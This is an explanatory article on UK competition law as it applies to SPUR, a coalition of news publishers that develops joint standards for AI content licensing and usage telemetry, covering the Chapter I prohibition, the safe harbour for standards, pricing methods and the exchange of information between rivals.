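# Competition law and the joint AI licensing standards of UK news publishers

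## SPUR and the UK rules on agreements between competitors

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) is a non-profit group of news publishers that develops shared standards for how AI companies use and pay for journalism. Five British news organisations launched it on 26 February 2026: the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph. They say AI developers copy news from the open web without permission or payment, and they want developers to take out licences instead. But the five compete with one another, and the Competition Act 1998 prohibits businesses from making agreements that restrict competition in the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, enforces this rule, known as the Chapter I prohibition.

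Whether rival publishers may agree on how AI companies should license their news depends on the content of the agreement. Agreeing on a common format for recording each use of an article is probably lawful, but agreeing on a common price for that use almost certainly is not. Much of what SPUR's leaders have discussed in public falls somewhere between the two.

### From five founders to more than 80 members

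Tobitt (2026), in *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*, traces SPUR to a conference in June 2025, where Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, called for a "kind of NATO for news". Slade thought publishers had good reason to collaborate because each was spending more every year on "trying to hold stuff back". Anna Bateson of the Guardian and Anna Jones of the Telegraph spoke on the same panel. Eight months later those three, with Tim Davie of the BBC and David Rhodes of Sky News, signed an open letter inviting publishers around the world to join SPUR.

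The letter, which InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* reprints in full, lists six aims. SPUR would develop shared industry standards, reduce friction in licensing, and look for gaps in the technical tools that protect intellectual property. It would also steer AI developers towards rights-cleared channels, assess existing infrastructure, and make the use of journalism transparent at scale. Most of these aims concern the practical machinery of licensing. An earlier promise in the letter, that publishers will "receive fair value" when AI developers use their work, matters more for competition law. The signatories named no price or method of calculating one, so the legal risk lies in how SPUR's members later define "fair value".

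The headline of an early report, Journalism UK's *BBC, FT, Guardian, Sky and The Times unite in SPUR coalition*, wrongly lists The Times as a founder in place of the Telegraph, though the article's text correctly names Telegraph Media Group. According to a note at the end, an AI assistant drafted the article before a human edited it.

Mediahuis, a publisher based in Belgium, became SPUR's sixth founding member on 11 May, as Tobitt reported in *Mediahuis joins ‘NATO for news’ AI licensing group SPUR* (2026). On 3 June, at a congress of news publishers in Marseille, SPUR announced 30 new members, bringing the total to 36. One of them, the French publisher CMA Media (unrelated to the regulator), joined as a founding member. By October, SPUR had released a standard for tracking how AI systems use news. More than 40 further members joined that month, including The New York Times, Agence France-Presse,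 The Economist and The Atlantic. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) put the membership at more than 80, across over 20 countries.

Even that figure understates how many publishers now have some tie to SPUR, because several members are associations. The Independent Community News Network, which joined in October, has 120 small publishers of its own (Granger, 2026, *AI doesn't adhere to borders*). Japan's national newspaper association joined at the same time. The European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA), which represents 33 agencies, had joined in August. According to EANA's *European Alliance of News Agencies Joins the SPUR Coalition as Affiliate Member* (2026), those agencies would get discounted SPUR membership and be represented in the setting of standards.

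Some SPUR members have more say than others. *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026) describes four tiers. Founding members pay higher fees and sit on the board, whether or not they were members in February. Standard members are the next tier, followed by associate members, who pay a nominal fee because they are small or want to show support without a full commitment. Trade bodies join as affiliates. The Associated Press has since become a founding member, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). That article also discloses that Press Gazette, the trade title that published it and much of the other reporting on SPUR, has joined as an associate.

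Owen (2026), in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, reported on 18 November that DMGT, the owner of the Daily Mail, had become the latest company to join the board. This put the publishers of the Mail, the Telegraph, the Guardian and the Financial Times on the same board as the country's two best-known television news operations.

SPUR needs a large membership to achieve its purpose, but its size also increases its legal exposure. Bateson said in June that the coalition's "collective strength will help legitimise the standards we create", and an AI company surely has little reason to adopt a standard that only five publishers use. But a larger membership also raises the members' combined share of any market the CMA might examine, and so increases the harm that a bad agreement among them could do.

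### The limits SPUR has set itself

The SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions* (June 2026 version) states that SPUR is "not a collective licensing organisation", meaning a body that licenses the works of many rights holders and shares out the income. SPUR's role is to recommend standards and define best practice, and its founders and members "retain full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". When SPUR launched, Tobitt reported that it would not seek to set prices for AI use, though it would consider which pricing structures work best, such as whether an AI company should pay each time it fetches a page (pay-per-crawl) or each time it uses the content to produce an answer (pay-per-inference).

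The members' behaviour fits the promise of autonomy. The Guardian and the Financial Times had their own deals with OpenAI before SPUR became public. The New York Times has an agreement with Amazon and is suing OpenAI and Perplexity. At the Marseille congress, Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, asked how SPUR could be useful to a publisher like his, which has signed deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. His doubt is mild evidence in SPUR's favour, because the answer would have been obvious if SPUR sold licences or negotiated fees.

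Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, gave the congress a different, commercial reason for avoiding collective licensing. He said it would "minimise the outcome", whereas SPUR's members want to maximise the outcome "for everyone". The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) does not require proof that the parties to an agreement intended to restrict competition, but it allows the regulator to take their intention into account. McCabe may have meant only that better tools will help all the members bargain, but his remark could also be read as describing the aim of a cartel.

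The disclaimers help SPUR only as far as its conduct matches them. The regulator looks at an agreement's content, objectives, and economic and legal context, and what the organisation calls itself is at most a small part of that context. WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers and a SPUR affiliate, has a published policy that it will not enter into any discussion that may infringe competition law. SPUR's questions and answers do not mention competition law. Given its membership, SPUR would be reckless not to have similar internal rules, and it may well have them.

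### How the members compete

The founders are rivals in the ordinary sense. CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), written by a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group, notes that the Telegraph and the Guardian could be seen as competitors "in all other respects". They compete for the same stories and many of the same readers. But the more important market for SPUR is the sale of publishers' content to AI companies, where its members are in different positions.

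The CMA treats two businesses as actual competitors if they are active in the same market. The Guardian and the Financial Times easily meet that test, since both have deals with OpenAI and have sold Google the right to display their journalism in AI products. The BBC and the Telegraph had no AI licensing deals when SPUR launched, but the rule also covers potential competitors, which are businesses with "real, concrete possibilities" of entering the market within a short time. A wish to enter is not enough, but proof that the business will enter is not required. The BBC and the Telegraph very probably qualify, because a publisher with an archive and a daily output of news needs little more than a signed contract to become a seller.

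Publishers could reply that their archives are complements, not substitutes. A company training a large model may want the Financial Times, the Guardian and every other publisher, in which case a sale by one takes nothing from another. This argument has some force for training but much less for grounding, where an AI system retrieves text at the time of answering and bases its answer on it. One accurate report of an interest rate decision will often serve as well as another, so the publisher that charges less may win the business. It is unclear how the CMA would define these markets, but SPUR could not safely assume that its members do not compete in them.

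The Chapter I prohibition appears to cover the BBC when it licenses content to technology companies, although the BBC is a public body funded largely by a licence fee. The prohibition applies to "undertakings", which the CMA defines as any entity engaged in economic activity, including a public entity, regardless of its legal status or how it is funded. Licensing content for payment is an economic activity. The CMA's definition does not mention the BBC by name, so this conclusion is an inference from the general rule, though a straightforward one.

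The prohibition does not cover agreements between companies in the same corporate group, because they count as a single undertaking. DMGT had tried to buy the Telegraph, and if it had succeeded, the Mail and the Telegraph could have settled a joint AI policy internally. Instead, the German group Axel Springer agreed in March 2026 to buy the paper for £575 million, as Dawn's *German media group Axel Springer buys UK’s Telegraph for $766 million* (2026) recounts. *The Telegraph’s Long Takeover Saga Finally Ends as Axel Springer Completes Takeover* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) reported that the sale was completed in June. The Mail and the Telegraph therefore came to SPUR's board as separate businesses, and competition law applies in full to anything they agree there.

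### What the Chapter I prohibition covers

The prohibition covers three kinds of coordination. An agreement exists when businesses express a common will to cooperate, and it need not be a contract. In a concerted practice, businesses reach no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, and then act on it in the market. The third kind is a decision by an association of undertakings, a body through which businesses of the same type represent and defend their interests. SPUR fits that description closely. A standard that SPUR only recommends can still fall under the prohibition. If members discuss a recommendation and then each follow it, their parallel conduct could amount to a concerted practice.

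Coordination is unlawful only if it has as its object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition within the UK, is capable of affecting trade there, and restricts competition appreciably. In judging whether a restriction is appreciable, the CMA has regard to a European Commission notice under which agreements between competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less do not appreciably restrict competition. An agreement among only small local publishers might fall within that threshold. One that includes the BBC, Sky News and the owners of four national newspapers probably would not, and the threshold does not protect agreements with an anti-competitive object in any case.

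The UK prohibition can apply to SPUR's foreign members. In its 2023 guidance, the CMA treated it as covering agreements that the parties implement, or intend to implement, in the UK, wherever they are based. The CMA also noted a government plan to extend the prohibition to some conduct abroad that has effects in the UK. Complying with UK law does not protect SPUR's members from liability under EU or US competition law.

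### Object and effect

The words "object or effect" divide the cases into two groups, and an agreement's fate often turns on which group it falls into.

A restriction by object is an agreement so likely to harm competition by its nature that the regulator need not prove any effects. Courts and regulators have put price-fixing, market sharing, bid rigging, agreements to limit output or sales, and exchanges of competitively sensitive information in this category. Information is competitively sensitive if it reduces a rival's uncertainty about how a business will act in the market. In principle the CMA interprets the category strictly. But an agreement can fall within it even if restricting competition is not its only aim, so a sincere wish to save journalism would not take a common price list out of the category. The parties may point to benefits for competition as part of the context if those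 benefits are proven, specific to the agreement and significant. They then have to persuade the CMA that the agreement could do no harm, or even helps competition, although agreements of its type usually do harm.

An agreement that does not restrict competition by object may still restrict it by effect if it is shown to harm, or be likely to harm, competition in its market. The harm can be to price, output, quality, variety or innovation. A restriction by effect requires some market power, but less than would make a single company dominant. To judge the harm, the regulator compares the actual market with what it would have been without the agreement.

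For SPUR, the alternative in that comparison is not obviously a free and open market. Microsoft has been piloting a marketplace for AI content, and Amazon has planned something similar. Without a publishers' coalition, the buyers might write the rules. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen of The New York Times made roughly this point in October when she said her company wanted standards that are "not unilaterally set by tech platforms". Some lawyers might make the argument more narrowly than she did and confine it to tools and formats. If each publisher accepts Microsoft's method of counting uses, the market may well be no more competitive than if publishers propose their own. That does not mean publishers need to agree on a price for each use.

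The CMA also accepts that cooperation generally does not restrict competition if the parties could not have carried out the project alone, unless a less restrictive form of cooperation would have been enough. No single publisher can create an industry standard, so SPUR's technical work fits this reasoning well, but licensing does not. To show the founders' good faith, McCabe told the Marseille congress that they are "organisations that can get deals" by themselves. An opponent would quote this remark if the founders ever claimed that they had to negotiate together.

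### The section 9 exemption

An agreement that restricts competition, whether by object or by effect, can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh its harm. Section 9 of the Competition Act sets four conditions, and the agreement must meet all of them:

- It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.
- Consumers must receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
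- The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- The agreement must not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The condition about consumers is awkward for publishers because the CMA counts every direct or indirect user of a product as a consumer, including businesses that use it as an input. If the product is licensed news, the AI companies are consumers, as are the people who use their systems. Benefits that go only to the parties to an agreement do not count, so SPUR's members could not rely on the extra money they would earn. They would have to show, for instance, that a common approach cuts the cost of negotiating with hundreds of publishers, or gives AI users more reliable answers, and that these gains at least make up for the harm.

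Indispensability would probably be the hardest condition to meet for any agreement that involves price. A common way of reporting use might cut negotiating costs on its own, and if it did, a common fee would not be indispensable.

The parties to an agreement must prove with cogent empirical evidence that it meets the four conditions for exemption. The AI licensing market is young, so there is little such evidence, and the best of it is the terms of existing deals, which competitors should not share with one another. SPUR cannot ask the CMA to certify that its agreement is exempt. Businesses assess their own agreements, and an exemption lasts only while the facts continue to satisfy the four conditions. Block exemptions automatically protect certain categories of agreement, but those for competitors cover joint research and development and specialisation in production, and neither is a natural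 fit for a licensing standard.

### Why copyright does not settle the matter

Where an AI company needs a licence to copy an article, the copyright owner can refuse one or set a price that nobody will pay. Each of SPUR's members may do this alone, but competition law can stop them from agreeing to do it together, even though the articles are their own property.

Each publisher's copyright covers only its own work. If the Financial Times refuses a licence on its own, the Chapter I prohibition does not apply because there is no agreement. (The Chapter II prohibition separately bars dominant companies from abusing their position.) The AI company can still go to the Guardian or the Telegraph, which limits what the Financial Times can charge. If the three publishers agree on a joint response, the AI company loses that alternative, and each publisher gains a say over the others' terms that copyright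 did not give it.

Courts have allowed joint sales of media rights, but on narrow grounds. In a 2009 case that the CMA cites, the Court of Appeal accepted that racecourse owners could sell media rights to their races collectively to bring a new company into a market where only one had operated. The judges found that the entry would otherwise have been practically impossible, and added that the position might change once the first licences expired. A restriction is not justified merely because a project would be harder or less profitable without it. News publishers would struggle to make a similar argument, since OpenAI alone has signed around 20 deals with them.

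### Penalties, and the absence of a challenge so far

A prohibited agreement is void, so no member could enforce it against another, although a court may be able to remove the offending terms and keep the rest in force. The CMA can also impose fines. Third parties can claim damages, and the obvious claimant would be an AI company that overpaid because its suppliers had fixed the price.

As of early December 2026, neither the CMA nor any AI company appears to have publicly challenged SPUR on competition grounds. This is weak evidence that SPUR complies with competition law. The CMA does not approve agreements in advance or investigate everything it could, and an agreement that is harmless today may become unlawful as the market changes. AI companies also have a motive to look for a breach, since several are already facing publishers in court.

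SPUR could approach the CMA first. In its plain-language guide, *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), the regulator invites businesses to write in if uncertainty about the law is putting them off a collaboration that might benefit consumers or the wider economy. It will not give legal advice and says it is unlikely to act in every case.

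## SPUR's standard for tracking AI use of news

When a crawler (a program that visits websites and copies their pages) fetches an article, the publisher's server records the visit but not what the AI company does with the text afterwards. The company may use one stored copy to answer a thousand questions, while the publisher sees only a single visit from months ago. SPUR's first standard, the Content Telemetry Standard, gives AI companies a common format for reporting those later uses to the publisher. Telemetry is the automatic sending of measurements from one system to another.

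David Buttle, a co-founder of SPUR, worked on the Financial Times' deal with OpenAI. He told the journalist Ulrike Langer in July 2026 that early agreements of that kind were not based on usage data. OpenAI could count how often it used a publisher's articles, but the publisher had to price the deal without that information.

The CMA considers that standards generally increase competition and lower costs. But businesses can use a standard to shut others out, so it matters who writes it, who can use it and what happens to companies that ignore it.

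### One article, five events

Suppose the Telegraph reports on a rail strike, and later that day a commuter asks an AI assistant whether the trains will run. The standard divides what happens next into five events.

| Event | When the AI company reports it | The Telegraph's article |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Its system fetches the content from the publisher's site or from a stored copy | The assistant collects 30 articles about the strike, including this one |
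| Grounded | The content enters the material from which the system writes its answer | The assistant loads three of the 30, including this one |
| Cited | The answer credits the content or links to it | The answer names the Telegraph as the source of the strike dates |
| Presented ("displayed" in the June draft) | The user sees some of the content | A card beside the answer shows the headline and first line |
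| Engaged | The user acts on the content | The commuter clicks through to the article |

For each event, the AI company reports back what happened, when, and which piece of content was involved, according to Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* Some events need further detail, such as whether an engagement was a click, a copy or a share.

OpenAttribution, a British non-profit company, has a closely related format that gives an idea of what a full record looks like. Its sample grounding event includes the article's web address, whether the system used a stored copy, and how many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) the model took in, which was 4,200 in the sample. If a second commuter asks about the strike that afternoon, the assistant may answer from its stored copy. The Telegraph's server would not register this use, but the assistant would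 still report a new grounding event. The publishers of the 27 articles that the assistant fetched but did not load would receive only a retrieval report.

A model can load an article without using it, so OpenAttribution overstates when it describes grounding as the boundary that captures what "actually influenced the response". COUNTER, which sets usage standards for scholarly publishing, has so far concentrated on a narrower measure, which is content that the system incorporates into the final answer, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable and Trustworthy* (2026) explains. Publishers and AI companies may later base payments on these counts, so AI companies have a good reason to want a say in the definitions.

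The counts also depend on trust. A publisher can check a retrieval against its own server logs, at least when the system fetches the page afresh. Only the company that might have to pay can observe the other four events. Langer points out that even a cryptographic signature would prove only who sent a report, not that it was true or complete. Buttle expects publishers to negotiate audit rights and expects intermediaries to do the checking.

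### From the June draft to version 1.0

SPUR published a draft of the standard on 12 June 2026. *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content* (Tobitt, 2026) gave the deadline for comments as 10 July, but SPUR later moved it to 24 July. Version 1.0 followed on 2 October.

The October version covers images, video and audio as well as text. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, also reported that it combines more easily with C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of media came from. SPUR probably changed "displayed" to "presented" because of the wider coverage, since an assistant plays an audio clip rather than displaying it. According to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*, the consultation also led SPUR to strengthen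 privacy protections and make the reporting less dependent on any one vendor.

The June draft came with a separate set of requirements for AI developers that want SPUR's accreditation. The SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* has a single grade, "Compliant", which a developer earns by reporting every event individually and in real time to a destination the publisher chooses. A publisher can make this reporting a condition of a licence by referring to the profile in it. An intermediary passes the reports on and shows each publisher only its own events, which is a sensible precaution because figures on a rival's sales to AI companies could be competitively sensitive.

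When version 1.0 came out, no leading AI company had committed to sending the reports. Three smaller firms that connect publishers with AI developers (TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS) had told SPUR they planned to build the five events into their products.

### The soft safe harbour

In paragraphs 9.15 to 9.24 of its guidance, the CMA describes a "soft safe harbour" for agreements on standards. Participation must be unrestricted, the procedure must be transparent, compliance must be voluntary, and access to the standard must be on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. An agreement that meets these conditions will normally fall outside the Chapter I prohibition, and the parties will not normally need to assess it further.

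If an agreement misses a condition, the standards body must assess for itself whether the standard restricts competition and, if so, whether the section 9 exemption applies. Missing a condition does not make the agreement unlawful or create a presumption against it. SPUR probably has to make this assessment, because it meets most of the conditions reasonably well but falls short on participation.

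#### Who can take part

The CMA expects all competitors in the markets affected by a standard to be able to take part in choosing it, including in the preparatory work. It also expects the rules for allocating votes to be objective and non-discriminatory. The SPUR Coalition limits full membership to organisations whose primary activity is creating original journalism. AI developers and makers of tracking tools do not qualify. Most book and academic publishers do not qualify either, although AI systems retrieve their work too.

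SPUR would be defining the affected market too narrowly if it argued that its standard affects only the sale of news to AI companies, where the competitors are news publishers and nearly all of them can join. A standard can also affect the markets for the technology it uses, for rival standards, and for testing and certification. SPUR's format directly affects tools for tracking AI use, and its "Compliant" grade is a form of certification. The CMA would also be unlikely to ignore the companies that have to install the software.

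The founders' seats on SPUR's board raise a related difficulty, because they come with higher fees, which favour the largest publishers. The founding tier has stayed open to newcomers, and a fee that any publisher may pay is at least an objective criterion. But if the board decides what goes into the standard, small publishers have less influence than large ones and technology firms have none. OpenAttribution gives every member one vote and leaves its specification to a technical committee independent of its board. SPUR could adopt similar rules. It was still setting up its legal entity after the summer consultation, so it would have had little to undo.

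In SPUR's favour, anyone could comment on the draft. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, invited "publishers, platforms, model labs and developers alike" to criticise it, and Microsoft and the web infrastructure company Fastly came to a feedback event in London. SPUR has since created a Licensing Advisory Board for companies that build the infrastructure between publishers and AI systems or license journalism for AI. The board's stated purpose is to have standards "shaped and agreed by the ecosystem that will run on them" (quoted in Sweeting, 2026, *Controlling the Machines*). SPUR has invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join, but none had confirmed by early October.

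These steps help, but commenting on the draft does not give a company a vote. According to Springer, OpenAI did not comment on the draft. The advisory board came only with version 1.0. It will have about 20 members, and SPUR chooses them, so a small AI developer has no seat unless SPUR invites it.

#### The X/Open Group decision

The CMA cites a European Commission decision about the X/Open Group, an alliance of computer makers that wrote a common software standard in the 1980s and restricted its membership. The group made its standards public, but the Commission still found a restriction of competition. Outsiders could not influence the results, and they missed the technical know-how that members were likely to gain. They also could not implement a standard until the group adopted it, while members could start early. The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement because its benefits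 outweighed the harm.

SPUR has a better case than X/Open on timing, because outsiders could read the draft from June and start building nearly four months before version 1.0. It resembles X/Open more closely on influence and know-how, because a working group had prepared the draft before the public saw it. But X/Open's members made the computers that would run their standard, whereas SPUR's members are asking other companies to run theirs. SPUR's members therefore gain little from a technical head start, while companies outside the group have more reason to object to definitions they did not write.

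The CMA accepts that restricting participation may be harmless in some situations. One is when several standards compete, but this is only partly true here because most of the alternatives do a different job. Another is when the standard would have been impossible or unlikely without the restriction. SPUR could plausibly argue that AI companies had little reason to help design a system for reporting on themselves and might have stalled it. That might justify having only publishers draft the standard, but it is a weak reason to exclude AI companies from decisions on later versions when SPUR is already asking them for advice.

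SPUR's strongest argument is that the restriction was temporary. The CMA allows a small group to start the work to make quick progress, as long as all competitors can take part at major milestones. The summer consultation was arguably one such milestone. The next may be the rules for checking whether AI companies' reports are true, which SPUR put on the agenda for its technical committee's first meeting on 15 October. Opening that committee to AI developers and measurement firms would strengthen SPUR's legal position more than an invitation-only advisory board would.

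#### A transparent procedure

Interested parties must be able to learn about planned, current and finished work in good time at each stage. SPUR announced the draft, extended the comment period and published version 1.0 on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. These steps probably satisfy the condition for the period after 12 June, but the earlier drafting was less visible. Publishing a timetable for future versions and a record of why SPUR accepted or rejected each comment would solve most of the problem with little effort.

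#### Freedom not to comply

The standard is voluntary for AI companies. SPUR's members are also free to support other projects. According to RSL (2025), for example, the Guardian and the Associated Press both endorse Really Simple Licensing, a machine-readable format in which websites state their terms for AI use.

The licence condition in SPUR's profile could cause a problem if SPUR's members agree that none of them will license articles without usage reports. An AI company that wants any of their journalism would then have to adopt the standard, so it would no longer be voluntary in practice. SPUR can supply the wording, but it should let each member decide whether to use it.

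#### Access, and why it does not set the price of news

The CMA's rules on access address a problem familiar from the mobile phone industry, where a manufacturer often cannot follow a technical standard without using inventions that other companies have patented. Once the industry depends on the standard, a patent holder could demand an excessive fee. The CMA therefore expects participants who want their patented technology in a standard to promise, in writing and irrevocably, to license it to anyone on FRAND terms. They must make this promise before the standard is adopted. They should also disclose relevant patents in good faith, unless the standards body requires royalty-free licensing.

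SPUR describes its framework as open source, and FRAND terms can include free access, so a developer should be able to use the format without paying SPUR. But an outside firm may have contributed an idea it has patented. Open-source licences differ in how far they cover patents, so SPUR would be wise to get a written promise from each contributor about its patents.

None of this would oblige the Guardian to license its journalism at a "reasonable" price. The CMA is mainly concerned with patents, but it applies the same principles to any other intellectual property that in practice gives its owner control over the use of a standard. Copyright in a news article doesn't give the publisher that control, because a developer needs no rights in any article to implement the standard. It can install the reporting software before signing any deal and test it on text that is out of copyright.

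An AI company therefore could not use a FRAND promise about the reporting format to demand the Guardian's archive, and publishers could not use it to defend a fee they had agreed among themselves. This would change if SPUR made a paid licence from its members a condition of the "Compliant" grade, because the members' copyright would then determine who could fully meet the standard.

Sweeting compares SPUR's project to the DVD. Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the encryption on their discs. Any manufacturer that wanted its machines to play the films had to sign the licence, so the studios could dictate how the machines worked. SPUR has given away the technology, so it has no such hold over AI developers. Its members' power lies in their ability to withhold their articles, and each member has to decide alone whether to do so.

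### Effects outside the safe harbour

If SPUR cannot rely on the safe harbour, the main issue becomes the standard's likely effects on competition. Harmful effects require market power, so the CMA would look at the market share of the products that use the standard. That share must be small, because no leading AI company has committed to the standard.

SPUR's standard could spread quickly. SPUR already has many members, and the standard could cover most AI use of news if a few big AI companies adopted it. The CMA does not treat a high share as proof of harm, because standards often work better when more of the industry uses them. For example, a reporting format that covered half of all news publishers would save an AI developer much duplicated work. A high share would matter more if SPUR's format prevented the use of other formats.

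#### Rival standards

The best-known alternative comes from the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for digital advertising. Its framework supports several ways of charging, including pay-per-crawl, and the Tech Lab asked both AI companies and publishers for input, as MediaPost's *The New Deal* reported. But Digiday notes that the Tech Lab's work focuses on the stage before a crawler takes a page, while SPUR's covers what happens to the content afterwards. A publisher might well use both. Really Simple Licensing also complements SPUR's standard more than it competes with it, because SPUR designed its reports to work alongside such licensing formats.

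COUNTER's measure is for scholarly content. OpenAttribution's work overlaps more with SPUR's, but both bodies have published profiles of the same underlying format, so they are hardly independent rivals. The strongest competition may come from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have all begun to introduce their own usage reporting. Publishers may find those reports less complete or harder to trust, and each publisher is free to reject them for that reason. If SPUR's members jointly rejected them, however, they would remove the main competitive check on SPUR's standard.

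#### Costs for small AI developers

Real-time reporting of every event could be expensive for a small company. A developer's assistant might answer 10,000 questions a day, fetching 30 articles and loading three for each question. If all the publishers required reports, the developer would have to send 330,000 a day, not counting those for citations and clicks. OpenAI or Google could easily absorb the cost, but a start-up might not be able to, so the standard could protect the largest AI companies from new competitors.

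This is only a risk so far, because nobody has published figures for what the system costs to run. SPUR is developing software to make adoption easier, and intermediaries could send the reports on a developer's behalf. The June profile also accepts reporting at any of the format's conformance levels, so a developer may be able to start by reporting only some events. A daily summary would be cheaper still and might well be enough for a small licence. SPUR would need to show why a small developer must report each event as it happens.

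If the standard did restrict competition, SPUR's members would have a better claim to the section 9 exemption than they would for an agreement on price. The CMA accepts that standards can reduce transaction costs for buyers and sellers, and AI developers would benefit directly from one format in place of dozens. Showing that the restriction was indispensable would be harder, because SPUR would have to explain why it could not have produced the same format with technology companies as full participants.

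#### Pressure on companies that do not comply

Good effects would not protect SPUR if it used the standard against competitors. The CMA treats an agreement as a restriction by object if it uses a standard as part of a wider plan to exclude actual or potential competitors. In the guidance's example, a manufacturers' trade body writes a standard and then pressures other companies to stop selling products that do not meet it. SPUR would come close to that if it urged phone makers or business customers to avoid AI assistants that do not send its reports.

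AI companies are mostly publishers' customers, but some also compete with publishers, so this rule may apply to them. An assistant that answers questions about the news competes with news sites for readers. Services such as Exa and Parallel, which give AI developers quick access to text from the web, compete with publishers' own licensing channels.

Buttle told Langer that AI companies which refuse to report their use will probably not get access to "the most valuable IP on the internet". If he meant that publishers will each decide separately to insist on data, this was a lawful prediction about the market. The same words would be damaging if evidence emerged that SPUR's members had agreed to withhold access from those companies. Digiday explained the logic of the project as dozens of publishers "moving in lockstep on blocks, telemetry and licensing standards". That wording is the journalist's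 and not SPUR's, but it is unhelpful to SPUR because it suggests coordination.

Some members have been testing their websites' defences against scrapers and plan to publish a version of the results. Buttle said, without naming any company, that many businesses have built a commercial model on infringing intellectual property and that publishers should "call that out for what it is". SPUR can publish accurate findings about unauthorised copying, but denouncing a company merely for not using its format would be much riskier, because that company might hold a licence for every article it uses and report to publishers in some other way.

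## Shared views on pricing methods and licence terms

SPUR's tracking standard lets AI companies count the uses of an article, but each publisher still has to decide what to charge for them. SPUR has ruled out setting prices but may favour a method of charging, such as pay-per-crawl or pay-per-inference. Tobitt reported that SPUR hopes to influence what Microsoft and Amazon choose for their content marketplaces. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant and former News UK executive, told Digiday that SPUR is about permission rather than price, but Digiday described the aim as having every use "tracked, priced and paid for".

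Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argued that today's deal structures and price precedents will be hard to change once they become normal, which gives publishers a reason to address pricing methods and licence terms now. But a method that rival publishers chose together would be just as hard to change, and the method can determine a good part of the price.

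### How the charging method changes the bill

In this fictional example, three newspapers, the Albion, the Beacon and the Courier, license their articles to the same AI company. In an ordinary month, the company fetches 100,000 pages from each paper and uses each paper's articles in 400,000 answers. In a busy month, it gives twice as many answers but fetches no more pages, because it works from stored copies.

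| Newspaper | How it charges | Ordinary month | Busy month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albion | 2p for each page fetched | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Beacon | 0.5p for each answer that uses its articles | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Courier | A flat monthly fee | £2,000 | £2,000 |

An AI company that expects rapid growth would rather deal with the Albion or the Courier, while a start-up with few users might prefer the Beacon. The papers therefore compete on pricing method as well as rate. If all three adopted the Beacon's method and rate, a busy month would cost the AI company £12,000 instead of £8,000.

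The pricing method alone does not determine the bill, since the Albion could switch to charging per answer and set the price at only 0.25p. But the AI company would lose the option of a flat fee.

### The rules on standard terms

The CMA uses "standard terms" to mean conditions of sale or purchase that competing businesses share, whether they write them themselves or take them from a trade association. The SPUR Coalition already offers one such term, the clause that makes usage reporting a condition of the licence. It also promises "responsible licensing frameworks", which could become a full model licence.

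A model licence that did not cover price would probably be lawful. The CMA thinks shared terms are unlikely to restrict competition if all competitors in the market can help write them, their use is voluntary and they are available to any business. In one of its examples, a trade association for electricity distributors writes voluntary terms on matters such as reliability and how the parties settle their accounts. The CMA sees no likely harm, although about 80% of contracts with end users follow those terms. It takes the same view of a construction contract that covers liability, termination and the builder's right to suspend work if the client does not pay. SPUR could write similar clauses on audits, or on a publisher's right to suspend access when an AI company stops reporting.

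SPUR should find the condition on participation easier to meet for standard terms than for the tracking standard. The relevant competitors are the businesses that sell under the terms, and most news publishers can join SPUR. Comments from AI developers could also be useful. In the CMA's example of shared home insurance terms, a consumer association helps with the drafting, which makes it more likely that customers will benefit.

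Terms that define the product need more care. Customers lose choice if all insurers cover the same risks, and the same could happen if all news licences permit the same uses. Suppose SPUR's model licence covered grounding but excluded training, and nearly every member adopted it. An AI company might then find no one willing to sell it training rights. The CMA's specific warning is about consumer products, but its general concern extends to any shared terms that fix the scope of what a customer buys. SPUR could draft versions with and without training rights and let each publisher choose.

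The CMA is much stricter about standard terms on price and sees "a serious risk" that they would restrict price competition. Terms that directly influence what customers pay, such as recommended prices or rebates, will generally be a restriction by object. Terms likely to harm price competition in other ways can be a restriction by effect, even if nobody has to use them. Standard terms have no equivalent of the soft safe harbour for technical standards, so SPUR would have to assess a model licence on its own facts.

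### The rules on exchanging information

Rivals can weaken competition by telling one another what they intend to do, even if they share no terms. The CMA starts from the principle that each business must decide for itself how to act in the market. A publisher may observe its rivals and adapt intelligently to what they do, but it may not have contact with them that reveals its plans or influences theirs if the object or effect is to distort normal competition.

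An exchange of information is a restriction by object if the information is competitively sensitive and could remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way the businesses will change their conduct. The CMA lists types of information whose exchange has led to this finding, including current and planned prices, production capacity, sales forecasts and commercial strategy.

Several of its examples come from *Lexon v CMA* (2021), in which the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld the CMA's finding against suppliers of nortriptyline, an antidepressant. The suppliers did not need to exchange specific prices to break the law. The tribunal found that, in the circumstances, one supplier's statement that its "strategy hasn't changed at all" was a restriction by object. Even a vague or misleading statement can break the law. So can sharing past prices that are available elsewhere, if hearing them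 from a rival gives reassurance about the future.

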